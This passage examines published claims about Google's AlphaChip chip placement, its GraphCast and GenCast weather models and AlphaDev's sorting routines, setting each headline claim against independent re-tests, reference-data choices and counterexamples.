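The wirelength term estimates the length of each wire as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points it connects, then adds up these estimates. For a wire joining points at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (4, 7), the rectangle is 3 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 9. Learned placers still commonly optimize this estimate, according to *DiversePlace* (2026), because routing the wires during training would take too much computation.

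The method works like this:

1. A program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first. It gives each grid cell a probability, and the program rules out cells that are too full and draws one of the rest.
3. The program then positions the clusters as if springs pulled connected parts together and overlapping parts pushed each other away.
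4. It calculates the proxy cost and gives the network the negative of that number as its reward.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that placements with high rewards become more likely, and the process starts again on an empty grid.

The network first trained on 20 other blocks for 48 hours (pre-training), then on the new block for up to six hours (fine-tuning).

### "Superior or comparable" on five blocks

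The abstract says that in under six hours the method produces layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The evidence came from five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for AI computations. Google's engineers had spent several months on the human layouts, which the company used in the previous TPU. The counts below come from Mirhoseini and colleagues' results table.

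| Measure | Blocks where the network did better | Blocks where the engineers did better |
|---|---|---|
| Worst negative slack | 5 | 0 |
| Total negative slack | 2 | 3 |
| Area | 4 | 1 |
| Power | 3 | 2 |
| Wirelength | 3 | 2 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 | 4 |
| Vertical congestion (one tie) | 2 | 2 |

"Superior or comparable" is a fair summary for area, power and wirelength, where the network was never more than 2% worse than the engineers. The phrase is harder to defend for total negative slack, which was 170 nanoseconds for the network and 98 for the engineers on one block, and 141 and 97 on another. But Mirhoseini and colleagues treated timing and congestion as limits to meet, and all the network's and engineers' layouts met the limits they gave.

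They also tested two automatic methods. RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other, took under an hour on one processor. It produced the shortest wires on three of the five blocks, but three of its layouts were unusable because they broke the timing or congestion limits too badly. The team ran it mostly on default settings and without its option for optimizing timing. Simulated annealing, the random search that also appeared in the dispute over graph problems, produced layouts with 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the network's. Both figures are parts of the proxy cost, and the team didn't report the final quality of the annealed layouts.

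The six-hour figure excludes pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues counted one GPU as ten ordinary processors. By that count, fine-tuning took up to 1,920 processor-hours per block. Pre-training took another 19,200, which a company can spread over every block it later places.

Other descriptions of the work varied in scope. A conference abstract in SIGDA's *ISPD 2021 TOC* (2021) limited the claim to "modern accelerator chips". Data Center Dynamics' *Google uses AI to speed up chip design* omitted "comparable" and said that the system worked "much better and faster than its human colleagues".

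### What outsiders could see

| | Disclosed in 2021 | Withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Number of blocks and their rough size; one public processor, Ariane | The circuits of the five TPU blocks |
| Comparators | Version of RePlAce; range of settings tried for annealing | Full settings of the commercial software; any result for a commercial automatic placer |
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours, general types of block | The blocks; the trained network; the effect on final timing and power |
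| Starting placements | The software that prepared the circuit knew the block's size and pin positions | That the clustering step used the rough cell positions from this software |

In January 2022 Google released its code under the name Circuit Training, but supplied two parts, the proxy cost and the spring method, only as compiled programs without source code. The paper set the proxy cost's congestion and density weights to 0.01 each, but the released code set them to 0.5 and 1.0. Changing these weights can change which term dominates the cost. For one layout in a later test, wirelength made up about 6% of the proxy cost with both weights at 0.5, and would have made up about 77% with both at 0.01.

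### The first independent assessment

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, compared Google's released code with simulated annealing, RePlAce, layouts by human experts, Nvidia's AutoDMP and a commercial placer from Cadence. They used Google's code for the learning itself but wrote their own versions of the two compiled parts and of simulated annealing. Cheng and Kahng had helped develop RePlAce, so they had a stake in the results.

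The main test used three open-source circuits, each in two manufacturing technologies, for six cases. Annealing produced shorter wires than reinforcement learning in five cases and a lower proxy cost in four, while reinforcement learning had better total negative slack in four. The commercial placer produced shorter wires than reinforcement learning in all six. On the two larger circuits, the human layouts were better overall. On 17 older academic test circuits, annealing always reached a lower proxy cost than reinforcement learning, and RePlAce reached an even lower one.

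The San Diego team also tested the undisclosed starting placements. On one circuit, the learned method produced wires 7 to 10% shorter from realistic starting positions than when all the parts started at a single point. However, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that removing the starting placement made almost no difference on a TPU block, and the San Diego team later found no benefit on a newer version of its own circuit.

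### Markov's criticism and Google's reply

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the San Diego results with an unpublished evaluation by a second team at Google in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that the 2021 paper withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. He also alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny, writing that he gave no evidence. They add that he co-wrote the unpublished evaluation and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he disclosed neither.

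Most of their reply concerns the San Diego experiments, and several of its points are sound. Cheng and colleagues did not pre-train the network, so it had to learn placement from scratch on every circuit. They used 26 processes to collect experience and 8 GPUs, compared with 512 processes and 16 GPUs in the original work. Some training runs stopped while the network was still improving. The circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, whereas Google worked at 7 nanometres and below, where congestion becomes a problem at lower densities.

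Goldie and colleagues also object to the commercial comparator because it is a secret program released years after their method. They describe a blind study from May 2020 in which their method beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. The design is good, and the study would be the best evidence in the dispute if outsiders could examine it. But Goldie and colleagues do not name the two placers or give the measurements because, they say, standard licences forbid public comparisons. Cheng and colleagues have published results for Cadence's placer, together with scripts that the company allowed them to share, so public comparisons are sometimes possible.

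### A rerun with pre-training and more compute

In 2024 Google named the method AlphaChip and released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The San Diego team used this network in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, trained for twice as long as recommended and repeated runs that failed. They also added a 7-nanometre technology, bringing the number of cases to nine. As a check, they ran the method on Google's public version of Ariane and got a slightly lower proxy cost than Google had published, so they had probably set it up correctly.

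The results below are for BlackParrot, one of the larger circuits, in 45-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Wirelength (m) | Total negative slack (ns) | Proxy cost | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 47.8 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
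| RePlAce, 2024 version | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's placer | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | under 12 hours' work |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. Here it shortened the wires by about 30% and let the method handle a 532-macro circuit on which training from scratch had failed. But the pre-trained network still produced longer wires than annealing. It used about 24 times as much computation, so the comparison was no longer unfair to it on computing budget, as it had been in 2023.

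Across the nine cases, the pre-trained network produced shorter wires than annealing in two, the human experts in two and Cadence's placer in none. Its total negative slack was better than annealing's in five cases according to the table of results, although the text gives six. It was better than Cadence's in three and never better than the human experts'. The timing results are less reliable than the wirelength results because they vary much more from run to run. In nine runs without pre-training on a single circuit, total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while wirelength stayed within about 4%.

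The age of the commercial placer made little difference. Cheng and colleagues tested Cadence's 2019 version on one circuit, where it produced wires about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's but somewhat worse timing.

The San Diego team overstates its case by listing every objection in Google's reply as fully answered. Its 7-nanometre tests used an academic model of the technology, and Google's public Ariane files lacked the information needed to measure final timing and power. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google advises users to pre-train on blocks from their own application. The team tried this only with flipped and shifted copies of the target circuit or smaller versions of it, and the results were worse than with Google's network. A company with 20 varied designs of its own might do better. Google also now recommends a newer program for placing the standard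 cells, but the team left it out of the main comparison because it wanted to test the 2021 method.

### A lower proxy cost is not a better chip

In the BlackParrot table, annealing has the lowest proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing. Across all nine cases, the pre-trained network had a better proxy cost than the human experts but worse total negative slack.

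Cheng and colleagues measured how well the proxy predicts final quality by comparing layouts of one circuit that all came from the learned method. They used Kendall's rank correlation. If C is the number of pairs of layouts that both measures rank in the same order and D the number that they rank in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

so the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. In the later study, with 30 layouts, τ was 0.40 for wirelength after routing, which means that the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total negative slack, τ was 0.09, or about 55% of pairs, hardly better than tossing a coin.

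Goldie and colleagues answer that these correlations are still positive, and that language models also train on a noisy goal, predicting the next word. They also object that the first study included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. This objection is partly reasonable, because any correlation looks weaker when all the layouts are similar, but a program that has already found several good layouts has to choose among similar ones. According to Goldie and colleagues, the Nvidia team behind AutoDMP found that comparable proxy measures correlated with final quality. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also reports that shortcuts such as clustering do little harm to the network's feedback, though a fairly accurate wirelength estimate can still be a poor guide to timing. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other influences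 on quality that wirelength estimates omit, including power delivery and the space around each macro.

A weak proxy undermines AlphaChip's 2021 win over annealing, because that comparison used only proxy measures. It doesn't refute the 2021 comparison with human engineers, which used commercial software to measure quality. Annealing's later wins on proxy cost are also weak evidence against AlphaChip, but the shorter routed wires that annealing produced are much better evidence.

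### Which objections public evidence can settle

| Part of the scope | Objection | Can public evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The annealing baseline of 2021 was too weak | Yes for public circuits, where a stronger version usually produced shorter wires; no for TPU blocks |
| Comparator | The commercial placer was too new | Mostly; a 2019 version also produced shorter wires on the one circuit tested |
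| Resource budget | The critics did not pre-train the network | Partly; they have now tested Google's network, but not pre-training on a varied set of in-house designs |
| Resource budget | The critics used too little compute and stopped too early | Mostly; longer runs with more compute did not change the overall result |
| Task class | The test circuits do not resemble modern TPU blocks | No, as long as the TPU blocks are secret |
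| Success criterion | The proxy cost is a poor guide to final quality | Yes for public circuits; no for TPU blocks |

The critics have had problems with openness too. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the prepared circuits behind the 45-nanometre results of 2023 and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can now regenerate those exact circuits, because the clustering program gave a different result each time. They have since fixed this and published their data and scripts.

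### Nature's addendum and use in Google's chips

*Nature* added an editor's note to the 2021 paper in September 2023 saying it was investigating, and began a second round of peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum that gave more detail about the method and mentioned production use on blocks with more than 500 macros. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum supports the authors' account of their work, but it did not give outsiders access to the TPU blocks.

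Google also cites its own chips as evidence. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium chip and 7 in a general-purpose processor called Axion. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) calls the layouts "superhuman" and says the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Engineers on a multibillion-dollar project have little reason to accept bad layouts, so this is evidence that the method is useful. It is weaker evidence of superiority, because Google hasn't said how many blocks it tried the method on or which alternatives it beat. In the first production chip, the team also improved the network's layouts with simulated annealing, which shortened the wires by about 1%.

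Google says a second internal team reproduced the 2021 results before the company released the code. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

### The claim that both sides' evidence supports

The original results and the later tests together would support this:

> We pre-trained a network for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks and then ran it for up to six hours on each of five others. We compared its layouts with ones our engineers had made over several months, and used commercial software to estimate the quality of both before detailed routing. The network's layouts had better worst negative slack on all five blocks, smaller area on four, lower power on three, and shorter wires on three. Total negative slack was better on two and worse on three. Both sets of layouts met our limits on timing and congestion. We compared the network with simulated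 annealing on proxy cost only, and we report no results for commercial automatic placers. We cannot disclose the blocks. In later tests by others on three open-source circuits, each in three technologies, our pre-trained network produced longer wires than a commercial placer in all nine cases and longer wires than human experts in seven.

To claim superiority over human designers or commercial tools in general, Google would need to publish some test blocks, perhaps from a retired TPU, with the human layouts and the software settings. If that is impossible, an outside team could run the comparison under a confidentiality agreement and publish the measurements. Either test should include several runs per block, a current commercial placer and well-tuned annealing, with all layouts judged after routing. Publishing the full blind study would also help, as would reporting how many production blocks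 engineers tried AlphaChip on before choosing another layout.

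## Machine-learned weather forecasts against physical models

Google DeepMind's claim for its weather model GraphCast was much more specific than Google's claim about chip layout, and outsiders can check it against public data. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GraphCast*, published in *Science* in 2023, that the model significantly outperforms "the most accurate operational deterministic systems on 90% of 1380 verification targets". A deterministic system issues a single forecast, while an ensemble issues many to show the range of possible weather. The sentence specifies the type of system GraphCast was compared with, the number of tests and the share on which GraphCast did better. It omits the test year, the grid and the error measure, but readers can find these in the paper.

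### How each model makes a forecast

A physical forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. To make this estimate, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its latest short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called an analysis, has values for every point on a global grid, including places without instruments. A numerical solver then applies the equations of atmospheric motion in short time steps. ECMWF's best deterministic forecast, HRES, covers ten days on a 0.1° grid and takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

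GraphCast starts from two analyses, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. Its grid has about a million points, 0.25° apart (28 km at the equator), with 227 values at each point. A graph neural network passes information between near and distant points and predicts all these values six hours ahead. The model uses each prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. The forecast takes less than a minute on one chip, not counting four weeks of training on 32 chips.

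Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining decades of observations with one version of its physical model. GraphCast depends on physical modelling for both its training examples and the weather state each forecast starts from. Lam and colleagues wrote that it shouldn't be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods.

### GraphCast on 1,380 targets

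A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is made. Lam and colleagues scored five variables at each of 13 heights and four at the surface, 69 in total, at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days. They left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases. The training data ended in 2017, and the main test year was 2018.

The measure was root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and analysis. On the 0.25° grid, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. Without the highest level, about 20 km up in the stratosphere, GraphCast's lead was significant on 96.9% of the remaining 1,280 targets. These percentages imply that it had a significant lead on at most one of the 100 targets at the highest level.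 Few users need forecasts for that height, so losses there matter less than losses lower down. The percentage of targets on which GraphCast did better doesn't measure the size of its lead, which was 7 to 14% for a standard measure of pressure patterns about 5 km up.

Lam and colleagues also took care to match the starting data. An analysis for noon uses some observations from after noon, and the more of these it includes, the easier the forecast becomes. HRES's analyses include observations from up to three hours later. ERA5's include observations from up to nine hours later at midnight and noon UTC, but only up to three hours later at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The team therefore started GraphCast at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. HRES runs from those hours stop before day four, so for longer lead times they used HRES runs from midnight and noon.

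Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts. Scored against ERA5, HRES would have had an error before its forecast began. The choice is reasonable and common, but it became important in the later dispute over records. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 papers by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), recommends starting both models from the same analysis and scoring them against independent data such as station measurements.

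### Why a smooth forecast gets a lower squared error

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time. Otherwise the forecast is 20 m/s too high in one town and 20 m/s too low in the other, which meteorologists call the double penalty, and the squared errors total 800. The average total over both outcomes is 400. A forecaster who predicts a 10 m/s rise in both towns is always wrong by 10 m/s in each, for a total of 200.

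| Forecast | Average squared error, two possible towns | Average squared error, four possible towns |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one town | 400 | 600 |
| Storm spread equally over all towns | 200 | 300 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 |

Suppose a storm with 20 m/s winds will hit one of four towns, each equally likely, and the other three will have no wind. Forecasting no storm gives a lower expected squared error than naming one town. If a town has probability p of being hit, the expected squared error of a forecast f is p(20 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest at f = 20p, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A network trained to reduce squared error learns to predict that average, which gets flatter as the storm's position becomes less certain. In this example, it forecasts 5 m/s for every town, so if the towns issue warnings at 15 m/s, none of them issues one.

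GraphCast's forecasts get blurrier at longer lead times, whereas HRES's equations keep its storms sharp. To test whether this explained GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest RMSE. GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the targets, so its lead was not mainly due to smoothing. Lam and colleagues acknowledged that the blurring may still limit the forecasts' value for some applications.

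### GenCast and the ensemble forecast

ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, represents uncertainty by running the physical model 50 times with small variations. If half the runs put the storm in one town and half in another, each run can still show a full-strength storm, while the ensemble as a whole gives each town a 50% chance of being hit.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues, 2023) introduced a learned ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model, like DiffDock, that generates a possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead from the two previous states. It repeats this step until the forecast covers 15 days. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and these forecasts make up the ensemble.

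The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ · average |member − other member|

In the two-town example, half of a large ensemble predicts 20 m/s for a given town and half predicts 0. Whichever town the storm hits, the members' average error is 10, and the average difference between pairs of members is also 10. The CRPS subtracts half the second average from the first, which gives 10 − 5 = 5, and lower is better. A single forecast of 10 m/s scores 10, and a forecast that picks one town also scores 10 on average. An ensemble therefore doesn't have to blur the storm to get a good score.

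Price and colleagues reported that GenCast had greater skill than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets (97.2% in the journal version), using 2019 weather on a 0.25° grid. As with GraphCast, each system was scored against its own reference, ERA5 for GenCast and the operational analysis for ENS, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced GenCast's successor. GenCast's abstract named the comparator and the number of targets, but it also said that GenCast "better predicts extreme weather", a broader claim than the tests of heat, cold, strong wind and cyclone tracks support.

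### Weather outside the training data

The GraphCast team had also tested extremes, but mostly moderate ones. They counted a temperature as extreme heat if it was in the top 2% for the place, month and time of day. GraphCast identified such cases better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but HRES was better 12 hours ahead. The 39 years of weather used to train a network include many examples of the top 2%, but none of a temperature higher than any in those years.

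Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared AI and numerical forecasts of record-breaking extremes in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in April 2026, with "Physics-based" replacing "Numerical" in the title. They defined a heat record as a temperature above every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month, and defined cold and wind records similarly. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave can break records in many cells and at many hours, so these are not counts of separate events.

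Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three deterministic learned models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. Over all land cases in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, though Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. On records of all three kinds, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, with the largest gap at short ones. The learned models also predicted too few records, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if the training data put a soft cap on their predictions.

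Even a perfect forecast of the average would show part of that pattern. A forecast of 10 m/s for both towns is correct on average, but it is 10 m/s too low when checked only against the town that the storm hit. Raising the threshold for inclusion makes the shortfall larger. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this for forecasts of the average in general, so growing underestimates are weak evidence of a cap. To check for this selection problem, Zhang and colleagues picked cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

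### A ranking that depends on the reference

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser 1.5° grid and varied the reference data. The table gives their errors in degrees for temperature forecasts two days ahead, with records identified from ERA5. The last row combines their figures to match the usual practice of scoring each model against its own reference.

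| Reference for measuring errors | HRES, all cases | GraphCast, all cases | HRES, heat records | GraphCast, heat records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 for both | 1.60 | 0.98 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| Operational analysis for both | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Each model's own | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.42 |

When both models are scored against the same reference, the model that does better over all cases also does better on heat records. HRES goes from a near tie over all cases to a 39% smaller error on heat records only when the models are scored against separate references. Much of the apparent reversal for heat may therefore come from differences between ERA5 and the operational analysis.

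Two other results support Zhang and colleagues. They tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on the operational analysis. When they scored it and HRES against that analysis, HRES was still better on records. The reversal for wind is also more robust. When both models were scored against ERA5, GraphCast's wind error was smaller than HRES's on all cases (0.59 vs. 0.65 m/s) but larger on records (1.59 vs. 1.35 m/s). HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with every combination of references.

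### Replies with learned ensembles

A deterministic model trained on squared error predicts an average, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality. The paper compares ensembles instead, using land temperatures from 2022. Its learned models are the operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2.

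The comparison used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Three days ahead, GenCast's score was 21% better than that of ENS, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better. Between 39 and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of ENS, compared with 11 to 21% for GenCast and 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Weather services normally correct an ensemble's known biases before using it. With a simple correction of this kind, ENS missed as few records as the learned models, but its Brier score was still worse than theirs.

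The choice of reference data affected this comparison too. ERA5 and the operational analysis agreed on fewer than half of the records that appeared in either, and against ERA5, ENS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues then compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are more independent of the models. The learned ensembles led again, by 7% and 10% three days ahead and by 16% and 19% three and a half days ahead. This is the best evidence that their advantage on record heat is real, though it covers only one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of ENS.

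Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on 2022 data, including a small version of GenCast. With ERA5 as the reference, all four beat ENS on heat and cold records from two to ten days ahead. On a version of the CRPS that counts only the range beyond the old record, their lead on heat records was 18 to 34% at two days and 2 to 10% at ten days. For wind records, three of the four beat ENS, but the small GenCast was 29% worse at two days.

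A model can score better on records overall and still forecast worse when a record occurs. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in score for record heat forecast two days ahead came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. When a record did occur, its full forecast was about 3% worse than that of ENS. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but city officials preparing for unprecedented heat need to know both results.

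Zhang and Engelke, who worked on the original study, told Physics World (2026) that they were testing probabilistic models and suspected these had similar limits. For heat, the two October studies are evidence against that suspicion. An event that breaks a local record may also resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. GraphCast forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall, about twice the regional maximum in its training data, up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues cite a possible explanation from *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, that the model had learned from similar storms in other regions.

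Messori and colleagues conclude that physical models still forecast record-breaking weather better than machine-learned models do, but their review covers only peer-reviewed papers and so excludes both October studies. They also note that almost all published tests on record-breaking weather used deterministic models trained to minimize squared error.

### Qualifiers lost between paper and headline

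In Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *GraphCast*, Lam (2023) called the model "the most accurate 10-day global weather forecasting system in the world". This description omits the restriction to deterministic systems, the 90% figure and the error measure, although Lam gives the first two elsewhere. The paper did not compare the model with ENS, which Price and colleagues described a month later as the world's top operational medium-range forecast.

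Lam also wrote that GraphCast can predict when heat will rise "above the historical top temperatures for any given location on Earth". Most readers would take the announcement to mean that GraphCast can predict record heat. Nobody had yet tested that systematically, and the paper had instead tested the top 5%, 2% and 0.5% of temperatures.

Headlines shortened the claim further. The Next Web's headline (2023) still attributed it to the company. Live Science's *Google's DeepMind AI can make better weather forecasts than supercomputers* compared the AI with supercomputers rather than with the forecasting model that runs on them.

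The finding about records lost qualifiers in the same way. The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper calls one physical model "physics-based models" and three deterministic models "AI weather forecasts", though the abstract names all four. The University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* and Tandon's (2026) headline, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, both omit "record-breaking", an essential qualifier because learned models often do better on moderate extremes. Tandon's article restores much of the scope by explaining the difference between deterministic and probabilistic models and quoting an outside researcher, Leonardo Olivetti, who calls the tested models an "older generation". In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke called physical models indispensable for the most extreme events,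 which is closer to the finding but again doesn't specify which AI models the team tested.

Wessel and colleagues' title is the most precise of these because it includes both "probabilistic" and "record breaking heat". But the "numerical weather prediction models" it mentions were a single ensemble, with and without statistical correction.

### Current use and the part of the claim that held up

Forecasting centres now run both kinds of model. ECMWF has a learned system, AIFS, and *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, December 2026) presents an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF has also begun making real-time learned forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. Combining the two approaches often works best, and according to Messori and colleagues, hybrid systems deliver some of the largest and most consistent gains in forecasting extremes.

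For separate models, the better choice depends on the use. Learned models usually predict a tropical cyclone's track better and physical models its intensity, as expected if the learned forecasts are too smooth. Messori and colleagues also describe a study of the economic value of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more of the events, so it was worth more where protection is cheap relative to the possible damage, while AIFS was worth more where protection is expensive because it raised fewer false alarms.

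GraphCast's lead on average error has held up well. Messori and colleagues write that learned models now match or beat physical ones on most headline scores. The untested condition that mattered was weather beyond the range of the training data, where a single smooth forecast is least useful. The original experiment and the later tests would support this:

"Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting" compares GraphCast, a model trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2017, with ECMWF's deterministic forecast, HRES. The comparison covers ten-day forecasts for 2018 on a 0.25° grid, with GraphCast scored against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. GraphCast had a lower root-mean-square error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and nearly all the exceptions were at the two highest levels. Its forecasts become smoother at longer lead times. It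 identified temperatures in the top 2% better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but not 12 hours ahead. The paper does not score rainfall, compare GraphCast with ECMWF's ensemble, or test record-breaking weather separately. In later tests by other researchers on record-breaking weather from 2020, HRES had smaller errors for wind, while the ranking for heat depended on the reference data.

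## AI-found algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind announced AI-found algorithms for sorting in 2023 and for matrix multiplication in 2025. GraphCast's lead depended on the test year, the grid and the reference data, but these tasks are defined exactly, so the algorithms can be proved correct. A method for sorting three numbers can be checked on every possible ordering, and algebra can show that a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices works for all such matrices. Both algorithms work, and the disputes are over broader claims about speed, what is impossible and who was first.

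### Short sorting routines

A general sorting program such as quicksort splits a long list into shorter and shorter pieces, then passes the shortest ones to small routines. A fixed-length routine, such as sort3 for three numbers, handles lists of exactly one length. A single long sort may call sort3 thousands of times.

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called AlphaDev to write sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out. They set up the task as a single-player game in which AlphaDev adds one instruction to its program each turn. The game runs the program on test lists and rewards correctness and speed. For sort3, the test lists cover every possible order.

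AlphaDev's sort3 has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. It removes an instruction from the step where the older code finds the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier comparison has already ruled out C, so comparing A with B is enough.

The team translated its routines into C++ and added them to libc++, a widely used standard library. The announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. The gain is smaller for long sequences because the short routines are only part of a long sort. If they take up 5% of the time, running them at 1.7 times the speed saves only about 2% of the total.

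A 1.7% gain is useful in code that runs this often, but someone who sorts millions of records will probably expect more from the phrase "faster sorting algorithms". Nature Asia wrote in its press summary that the new algorithms "outperformed existing state-of-the-art algorithms", but didn't give an input length. Mankowitz and Michi were more precise about hashing, a way of looking up stored data. They claimed a 30% gain only for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes.

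### Instruction count and running time

A shorter program isn't always faster. Modern processors carry out several instructions at once if none needs another's result, and they lose time when they mispredict which way a program will branch. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) replaced the routines quicksort uses for short lists with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two positions and swap the values if necessary. The programs ran significantly faster, although counts of comparisons and swaps had predicted no real advantage.

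Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, compared AlphaDev's 17 instructions with a simple C++ routine that recent compilers translate into 18. A compiler turns C++ into assembly, and different compilers produce different code. The ranking of sorting routines can also depend on the mix of inputs, as it did for graph heuristics, so Neri drew 32,768 test cases evenly from the 13 possible orderings of three numbers, ties included. AlphaDev's routine took longer on both processors:

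| Processor | Compiler | Extra time for AlphaDev's sort3 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | clang 15 | 7% |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | gcc 13 | 25% |
| Intel i7-10510U | clang 15 | 18% |
| Intel i7-10510U | gcc 13 | 29% |

Neri thought somebody had very likely written his routine before. If so, the human benchmark for sorting three numbers was weak. His test, however, covers only sort3 and uses AlphaDev's published assembly instead of the C++ version in the library. Compilers can't rearrange handwritten assembly as they can C++, which may account for part of the gap. His result doesn't contradict the reported gains over the old library.

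### "No program shorter than 17 instructions"

Mankowitz and colleagues also concluded that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3", but Neri published two such programs. Mankowitz's team had based the conclusion on enumerating roughly 10³² programs, using shortcuts, over more than three days.

Neri's first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop to save space. He wondered whether the team had meant only programs without branches, so he wrote a second one with no branches and 15 instructions. It compares all three pairs of values, combines the results into one number, and looks that number up in a small table that gives each value's place in the sorted order.

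The enumeration may still be correct for the programs it covered. It probably allowed only a limited set of instructions, without this kind of arithmetic and table lookup. If so, a claim that listed the permitted instructions would still be true despite both counterexamples.

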